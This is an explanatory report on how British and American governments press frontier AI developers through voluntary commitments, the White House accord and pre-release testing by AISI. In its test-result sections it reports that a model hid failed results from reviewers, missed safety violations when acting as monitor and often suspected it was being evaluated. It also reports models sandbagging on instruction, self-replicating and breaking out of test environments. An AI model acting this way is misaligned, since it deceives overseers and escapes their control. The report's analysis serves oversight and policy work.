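# Government guardrails for frontier AI and coordination between the United Kingdom and the United States

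## Who builds frontier AI, who tests it and what governments fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build them, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments worry that these models could help criminals break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon, and that their developers could lose control of them. Since 2023 the British and American governments have been looking for guardrails, which are voluntary or legal measures that keep the development or use of AI within safe limits. Both governments have changed their positions on how firm those measures should be.

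Much of the argument depends on the difference between voluntary commitments and statutory powers. A voluntary commitment is a legally unenforceable promise that a developer makes to a government. If a company promised to show each new model to government scientists before launch and then launched one without doing so, ministers could do little more than complain or publicly embarrass the company. A statutory power is one that a legislature grants by passing a law. If Parliament or Congress gave a public body the power to demand access to a model, a company that refused would be breaking the law.

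Britain's Labour Party pledged "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had introduced no such law by October 2026, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Ministers gained a power in 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it by October.

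A developer's control over a model depends on how the model is released. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can patch a faulty model, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. After that, nobody can recall them, and a skilled user can train a private copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

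### Where the developers are

The leading closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese. Britain has few frontier developers under its jurisdiction. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the obvious exception, but an American company owns it. Britain does have the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers.

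Most of the companies are in the United States, while one of the strongest public testing bodies is in Britain. Congress could pass a law that binds OpenAI at home. Parliament could legislate for any company that sells in Britain, but a developer that disliked the terms could keep its product out of the British market, which is fairly small compared with the American one. AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. This weakness became public in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

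This leaves AISI in an awkward position. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they build more powerful systems, and described its path as delicate now that calls for regulation are growing louder. AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, so it has reason to be careful about how it discusses them, and this becomes harder the more its findings support a new law.

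Chinese open-weight models complicate oversight for both governments. AISI can download and test these models without permission, and *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promised that the institute would look at open-source systems as well as closed ones. But AISI can download the weights only once they are public, when everyone else can download them too. An agreement between London, Washington and the American companies does not prevent this.

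### The two testing bodies

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up earlier in 2023. AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT asked it to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. The case for a state body was that most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could check the results, and that only governments hold the secret knowledge that some national security tests require.

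From the start, DSIT ruled out having AISI approve or block models. It wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would take no responsibility for a decision to release one.

AISI is still part of DSIT and calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, a critical account, Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, counts seven more such institutes founded in the two years after Britain's, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. Rachovitsa judges that only the British institute has ample resources. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, to press for a meeting it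 had first requested in July.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI's place alongside NIST suggests something about its character, since companies mostly adopt NIST's standards because they find them useful.

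Andy Burnham has been Britain's prime minister since July 2026. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* names Kanishka Narayan as AI minister and Jonathan Reynolds as a secretary of state in Burnham's Cabinet. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, chairs the Business and Trade Committee and has become one of Parliament's more persistent questioners on AI. Donald Trump is the US president and JD Vance is the vice-president. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. It is relevant to AI guardrails because the strongest models have become useful to hackers.

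### From Bletchley to "security"

In November 2023, Sunak's government held the first international summit on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Twenty-nine signatories, including China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a political commitment to identify shared risks and study them together. The governments also commissioned a scientific report on those risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The summit also produced an understanding with the leading companies about testing. In 2024, AISI reported that it had tested one frontier model before release and that companies were showing "real engagement" with the arrangement.

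For about a year the two countries worked together. The United States founded its own institute, the two governments agreed a partnership in 2024, and an international network of institutes followed. The politics had changed by February 2025, when both countries refused to sign the Paris summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. According to AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, DSIT announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. AI Now linked the new name to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and interpreted it as a turn towards military and intelligence uses. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in June 2025, also dropping the word "safety".

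Rachovitsa thinks a great deal changed besides the names. In Rachovitsa's account, AI security means protecting systems from outside threats and malicious people, while AI safety covers all harm, intended or not, to individuals and society. AISI removed phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material. NIST told scientists who partner with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expects of them. The two governments also proposed renaming the international network, but the other members refused.

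AISI still attends to more than security risks, although Rachovitsa concludes that both bodies now attend only to those. Its founding paper of 2023 listed four kinds of test: dangerous skills such as hacking or weapons work, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. DSIT used the last term to mean that human overseers might no longer be able to constrain what a system does. The work on society, bias and democratic debate lost its standing in 2025, but the work on loss of control did not. Peter Kyle, the secretary of state who oversaw the renaming, told Parliament that year that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. By the end of 2026, loss of control had become the government's main worry about AI.

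### What governments fear

The most immediate danger is hacking. In *AI cyber threats*, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in April 2026 that serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, but that new models could now do some of the work that used to take rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. Burnham later told MPs that November alone had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, and that there was evidence AI had played a part in an attack that forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

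Loss of control is harder to picture, but it became easier in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in several incidents did consequential things their operators had never intended. Officials worry most about a version that involves how developers now build their models. AI agents at these companies write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose ideas and test them. AISI's *Technical primer* calls this AI R&D automation. It creates a loop in which a more capable model does more of the research, and the research yields a more capable model. If the loop could run without human intervention, that would be recursive self-improvement. Many people use the phrase more loosely, for AI that builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement.

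Nobody has reached that point. People at the companies still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports that OpenAI has largely automated the training of new experimental models, according to an employee, with humans directing the experiments. Reaching that point would be dangerous if human control were weak, but, as Scribner points out, it would not be a disaster in itself.

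AISI gives two reasons for concern that apply well before full automation. First, if models gain dangerous skills faster, testers have less time to measure those skills and developers have less time to build protections. Second, the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation of models shapes the next, and an unnoticed flaw could be passed on. Specialists were already divided over how far automation will go when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gathered a group of them in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) traces their disagreements to different starting assumptions and examines what new evidence could settle them.

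### AISI's letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), raised the matter with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read passages aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and published the letter that afternoon.

The directors told Burnham that companies are already using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Recursive self-improvement, they wrote, "has come a lot closer in recent months". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the two company figures behind this assessment. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic, by its own count, had AI leading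 26 percent of its research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's figure compares a computing bill with a payroll, so it is a better measure of how heavily the company relies on agents than of how much faster its research goes. Anthropic's figure is more informative because it shows a trend, but people were still leading about three quarters of the work in August.

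They also had measurements of hacking ability. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete on its own. Woollacott reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that the doubling time had dropped below five months by February 2026 and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, compared with about 5.3 for doubling every five months.

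The directors wrote that no known safety technique can ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They said that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

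In AISI's own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra acted as a reviewer itself, it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of the transcripts it checked, Faisal reports, and in 51 percent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. This is odd, since more information should help. The written reasoning may have made bad behaviour look justified, though the percentages alone can't establish that. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the hope that AI systems can police one another once there is too much work for humans to check. Astra also suspected in 85 percent of runs that it was being examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside testing.

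The directors say that AI systems could do more and more of AI development, and that development could accelerate while the ability to monitor those systems weakens. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that if nothing changes AI could outgrow people's capacity to supervise and control it, and that the resulting harm could be significant. In the passage that Burnham read out, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, they also call it "highly uncertain" whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement.

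The directors are unsure how quickly capabilities will grow and whether control will fall behind. They express no such doubt when they say that nobody can currently guarantee how a model will behave or show that today's methods will work on stronger ones. A sceptic about recursive self-improvement could reject their forecast entirely and would still have to deal with those limits.

Burnham used bolder language than his advisers had, telling the committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) made it a core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham also said that it was not "all doom", and that he hoped to win agreement on a set of guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He had approached the companies before receiving the letter. According to his office,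 he spoke on 28 November to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and a call with Sam Altman of OpenAI was to follow.

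## Pressing developers without a law

No British law obliged Amodei or Hassabis to tell Burnham anything when he phoned on 28 November. Without such a law, a minister has to make cooperation more attractive to a company than refusal, and usually does so gradually. The first step can be a private call. If that achieves little, the minister can repeat the request in public, publish a description of good conduct, leave the executives to face a parliamentary committee, or negotiate a promise that the company signs. The minister can also threaten to legislate alongside any of these steps. Each step makes a refusal more visible, and so more damaging to a company that cares what its customers and investors think.

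Governments don't always take the steps in that order. In the autumn of 2026, British ministers started with a speech. A Commons hearing followed a day later, and the prime minister's calls came more than six weeks after that. The Trump administration already had a signed document from six companies. Governments can also make requests jointly, as a group of them did in November in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands.

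### Burnham's calls and his public request

According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should be doing. Such questions suit a private call because an executive may describe unpublished results more freely to a prime minister than to a committee or a journalist. Burnham could compare the two men's answers with each other and with the letter AISI's directors wrote to him the next day.

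Burnham's office published the questions without the answers, so outsiders can't hold either company to what its leader said. His last question also carried a risk, because a company that advises ministers on what to do about AI is helping to write its own rules. But ministers could hardly avoid asking, because the companies know far more than anyone else about their unreleased models.

On Monday 30 November, Burnham publicly asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models. The request was easy to accept because nobody could say when a company had failed to be "responsible". He was more specific about the agreement he wants between governments, under which developers would be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would be able to check how developers manage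 those risks. He said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. That should make it harder for a company to get a softer answer from one department than from another.

### Narayan's speech and AISI's areas for progress

Narayan (2026), the AI minister, set out the government's approach in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* at Imperial College London on 12 October. Narayan began with the mills of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's laws to protect the children who worked there had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as laws, and described AISI, which has about a hundred technical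 experts, as one such institution.

The comparison is a good argument for funding AISI, but it also shows that AISI lacks a legal right of access. An act of Parliament allowed the factory inspectors to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has many more experts than the inspectorate had inspectors, but it still needs developers' permission to examine their models.

Narayan told the audience that AISI would publish "an initial view of areas where we want to see particular progress" that afternoon. He presented this as the start of AISI's work on a shared understanding of technical standards. Publishing expectations can show a company what it could do to keep ministers satisfied, give its safety staff something to cite in arguments with colleagues who want to launch sooner, and give journalists and MPs a standard to judge the company by.

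However, the standard has to be precise. Suppose a government asks developers to report incidents quickly. A company that takes three weeks can say that was quick for a complicated investigation. If the government had asked for a report within 72 hours whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, everyone would know that the company was late. Areas for progress are among the least precise standards, since a company can make some progress in every area without ever reaching a particular level. In late November Burnham was still promising the details of the standards.

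The speech also threatened legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said, adding that the government would use every power it had and would not look to law alone. That sentence includes no date and no condition that would trigger a bill. Among past successes, Narayan was proud of banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, of announcing a social media ban for under-16s, and of standing up to "the richest man in the world". Two of those three are bans, so they are better evidence for legislation than for persuasion.

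He also admitted that Britain cannot be "an isolated island", because developers are distributing increasingly capable models openly. A minister can telephone Amodei, but there is much less point in telephoning the developer of an open-weight model once the weights are public.

### The Commons hearing of 13 October

The next day Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took evidence from three panels, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic went first and explained that they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to that evidence and to questions about how they work with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior government officials.

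That order helped the MPs. An MP rarely knows enough about a company's internal decisions to challenge a prepared statement, but a former employee does. The company's representatives then had to respond soon after the accusation was made. In a private call with a minister, a company doesn't have to answer a former employee's accusations in this way.

Select committees can call for witnesses and documents, but they have little means of punishing people abroad who refuse. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018 and faced little consequence beyond bad press. All four companies did send representatives in October 2026, which suggests that they would rather face uncomfortable questions than be seen to stay away.

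In his summary of the session, Byrne said that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", and that senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Byrne was launching an inquiry and had reason to sound urgent, but the second remark is damaging if it is even roughly right. Only a day earlier, Narayan had promised legislation "wherever necessary". A company that followed both events could reasonably conclude that no bill was close.

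The disagreement among the companies both hinders and helps ministers. A government that needs every developer's consent will tend to get only the terms that the most reluctant one will accept. But a company that already follows a strict practice may want its competitors to bear the same burden, and ministers can use it as an ally.

Byrne's committee is keeping its inquiry open indefinitely. It plans to track commitments, return to unanswered questions and check what companies and ministers tell it against independent evidence. This addresses the most common weakness of informal pressure, which is that people stop paying attention after the announcement.

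### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The Trump administration went further than Britain in one respect, by getting company executives to sign an agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was giving the keynote at his company's developer conference that day.

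Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
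2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The line about hacking was clearly a response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments.

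Large companies, particularly banks, already manage financial risk this way, and one advantage is that it creates a written record. Directors who have received a written warning from an auditor will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know, and in the United States shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings. A company that advertises an independent audit but never commissions one might also face action from the authorities that police deceptive business claims. Laws on other subjects can therefore give a voluntary promise a little legal force.

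The accord's weaknesses lie in how compliance is checked. Each company appoints its own auditor, who reports to the company's own board, and the companies are to develop the audit standards together. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that this leaves the developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator of broadcasting and telecoms, so he can be expected to favour regulators, but his objection follows from the way the accord works. Outside standards are available, but industry also helped to write the one that Deutscher (2026) mentions in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. A startup called AIUC released this framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives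 of large firms.

Press accounts of the accord mention no deadline for any of the four layers, no penalty for leaving one out, and no government body with a right to see the audits. Trump did talk about outside supervision. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he planned to name someone within days to oversee the agreement. He made these remarks to reporters, and a company that wanted to resist such a committee could point out that it had signed nothing about one.

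It is also unclear how much the accord changed. Deutscher points out that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that such controls sometimes fail. OpenAI had disclosed in August that a model got around an internal control meant to keep it off the web. A promise to maintain existing controls can still help if it stops a company from dropping them under competitive pressure, but it doesn't fix controls that have failed.

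The participants disagreed about what they had signed. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Amodei called the accord only "a start". According to Rugaber and colleagues, Amodei told reporters on the day of signing that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", which was probably accurate.

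On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). In Basu's account, it directs the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and calls on Congress to write the new term into law. Neither Basu nor Deutscher mentions any new duty for developers. The change invites confusion because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), explains that the term in the accord refers to AI in general. The accord therefore places no special limits on superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

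### What became of the promises of 2023 and 2024

Companies have signed documents like this before, and researchers have had time to check the results. In July 2023 Joe Biden's White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them. Later rounds brought the number of companies to sixteen. The commitments included testing models for dangerous flaws before release with outside help, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do.

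In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and graded all sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

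Those scores measure only what companies disclose. A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, and there are reasonable security reasons for keeping quiet. But a government that relies on voluntary promises has to be able to tell whether companies are keeping them, and for eleven of the sixteen companies, the public record contained no evidence on this promise.

The British and South Korean governments obtained more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below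 them. Anyone could see whether a company had published its framework by the deadline, which made these commitments much easier to check than the American ones.

Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Most of the frameworks did not quantify how much risk the company would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make it pause development.

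The criteria are stricter than anything the companies accepted in Seoul, so a company can score low here without having broken its word. Many engineers would also say that nobody yet knows how to quantify the risk of losing control of a model. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, since the point of the Seoul text was for companies to decide in advance when to stop.

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish it within three months, but it took until August. The delay had no formal consequence because no government had provided for one.

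Google's case was less clear. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published the model card, the document describing the model and its safety tests, some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and had earlier described the March version as an "experimental" release. A regulator or a court would normally settle whether an experimental release that the public can use counts as a release. The Seoul signatories had given nobody that job, so both sides kept asserting their positions.

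Another weakness is that a new American president can quickly undo measures that rest on a predecessor's authority, and companies know they can wait for that. Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that imposed some duties on developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and then in June 2026 signed an order creating a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release.

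### Where the pressure comes from

Publicity is the easiest form of pressure to apply, and it works best on companies that need outsiders' confidence. A company seeking investors has good reason to avoid a public dispute with a government testing body, and by September 2026 both leading American developers were in that position. Basu describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

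Publicity can put pressure on a developer only after someone discovers the problem. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The warnings became public after the harm, and through journalists. They would become public sooner if companies had to disclose them, but compelling disclosure takes a law.

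Britain can also influence developers in a friendlier way, by offering expertise. AISI, which had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, says that developers continue to work with it because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk. AISI has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because developers get skilled testers who may find a dangerous flaw before criminals do. AISI may soon have more to offer, since the latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, alongside cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Even so, expertise did not secure access to the new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September. It gives companies a reason to cooperate, but they have the least time to do so when they are racing to release something.

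Procurement puts firmer pressure on developers because contracts are enforceable. A health service or defence ministry could refuse to buy any model that an independent body had not tested, and could require incident reporting in the contract. Britain's leverage is limited, however, because its public sector is a modest customer for companies that sell worldwide. A developer could also meet the conditions only for the version it sells to the government. The American government has far more buying power, but governments can also use procurement to press for weaker safeguards. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

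Developers also need electricity, land and planning permission for their data centres quickly. Rugaber and colleagues describe companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure while opposition to data centres grows in both American parties. A government could make support for a site conditional on outside testing of the models trained there. This looks like the most underused way to press developers, because a company cannot easily move a data centre after building it. But governments want the investment too. Trump praised the executives on 29 September for the growth their technology would bring, so he is unlikely to withhold a grid connection. Britain has a smaller share of the construction and would be competing with every other country that wants it. Conditions on British sites also would not cover models trained in the United States.

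A credible threat of law could strengthen all of these levers. If executives expect a strict statute, a voluntary arrangement becomes an easy way to influence its contents or to show that it is unnecessary. They need evidence to expect one, such as a published bill, the votes to pass it and a stated condition for introducing it. Neither government offered much of this in the autumn of 2026. The accord says, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which could be useful to a future Congress, since six companies have now accepted the four layers in writing. But Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves, and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. These statements give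 companies little reason to fear a federal statute soon.

Britain's threat is weak for a different reason. Its ministers say they are willing to legislate, but by October they had not acted on Labour's manifesto pledge. The government could easily publish a draft bill to show companies what refusal might lead to, even if ministers hoped never to pass it. It is harder to say whether Britain should pass such a law on its own.

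## Testing models before release

In pre-release testing, someone outside the company that developed a model examines it before the public can use it. The company can then still strengthen the model's protections, restrict who gets it or postpone the launch. A government can do this testing without a new law if the company agrees to provide the model. Early testing matters most for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

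Britain and the United States both rely on developers' consent to test models before release. Britain's AISI tests for a wider range of dangers than the American government does and publishes many of its results. The American review has a clearer timetable, but the government keeps the review's main criteria secret.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with individual companies, which give its testers a contact at each company and a routine for working together. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with AISI, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), AISI's director at the time. Google DeepMind agreed a research partnership in November 2025 that includes sharing data, and AISI announced a collaboration with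 Microsoft in May 2026.

Testers need different versions of a model for different questions. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may refuse to do something it is able to do. AISI therefore wants a version without those protections when it measures how good a model is at hacking, and only the developer of a closed model can supply one. It needs the version that customers will get when it tests how well the protections work.

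The result also depends on the tester's skill. Testers usually give a model a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and split a job into steps. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, by almost 40 percent, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A tester with a poor scaffold would have badly underestimated what those models could do.

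AISI tests models using questions and short exercises that a computer can mark, simulated computer networks, attacks by human experts on a model's protections, and studies of what people can do with a model's help. It normally runs each task ten times per model, because a model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 percent on the biology set and 48 percent on the chemistry set. Models outscored the experts in biology in 2024 and have since beaten the expert baseline by up to 60 percent. But someone can answer questions about an experiment without being able to carry it out, so AISI also asks models to write full laboratory protocols, scores them for feasibility, and has tested selected ones in a laboratory.

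AISI also found that people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group that had only the internet. This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded, and writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. The result is still more useful to a minister than an exam score, because it measures what the models add to what people could already find online.

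Loss of control is harder to test because nobody can safely create a real case. AISI instead looks for skills that a model would need to escape supervision. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. On simplified versions of that task, success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI also found that when testers told models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, the models sometimes could. As of the end of 2025, it had not seen any model attempt self-replication or sandbagging without prompting.

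Beaumont mentions no fixed period for any of this work. The time available must depend on when a developer hands over the model and when it wants to launch. A computer can mark a set of questions in hours, but a study with human volunteers or laboratory work can take weeks or months. A developer that gives AISI a model a few days before launch will therefore get a much better answer about hacking than about biology.

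AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the company. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to look for ways around their biological safeguards, and Beaumont says this exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. Until that December AISI shared its results mainly within government and with developers, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report that month combined results from many models without ranking developers, and left out the details of high-risk tasks to avoid helping criminals. In 2026 AISI began regularly publishing results for named models, so MPs and customers can ask a company about specific results.

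### How long safeguards hold

AISI's most encouraging result is that universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules, are taking longer to find. The government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the time AISI's experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The two models were released only six months apart.

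The improvement applies to certain kinds of malicious request, and protection varies a lot between companies. AISI has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break will deter a casual user but probably not an organised group, and one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. The delay is most useful on a closed model, because the developer can watch for suspicious use in the meantime and patch the weakness.

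### From Mythos to Zero Energy

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level exercises, which no model had been able to complete before April 2025.

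These exercises test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack on a company takes many connected steps. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. A range called "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

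AISI's range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms didn't count against the model. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos also failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part.

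In May, about a month after that failure, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. A pre-release test applies to one version of a model, and developers keep training, so a government that tests only the launch version could soon be relying on an outdated result.

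AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, called "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

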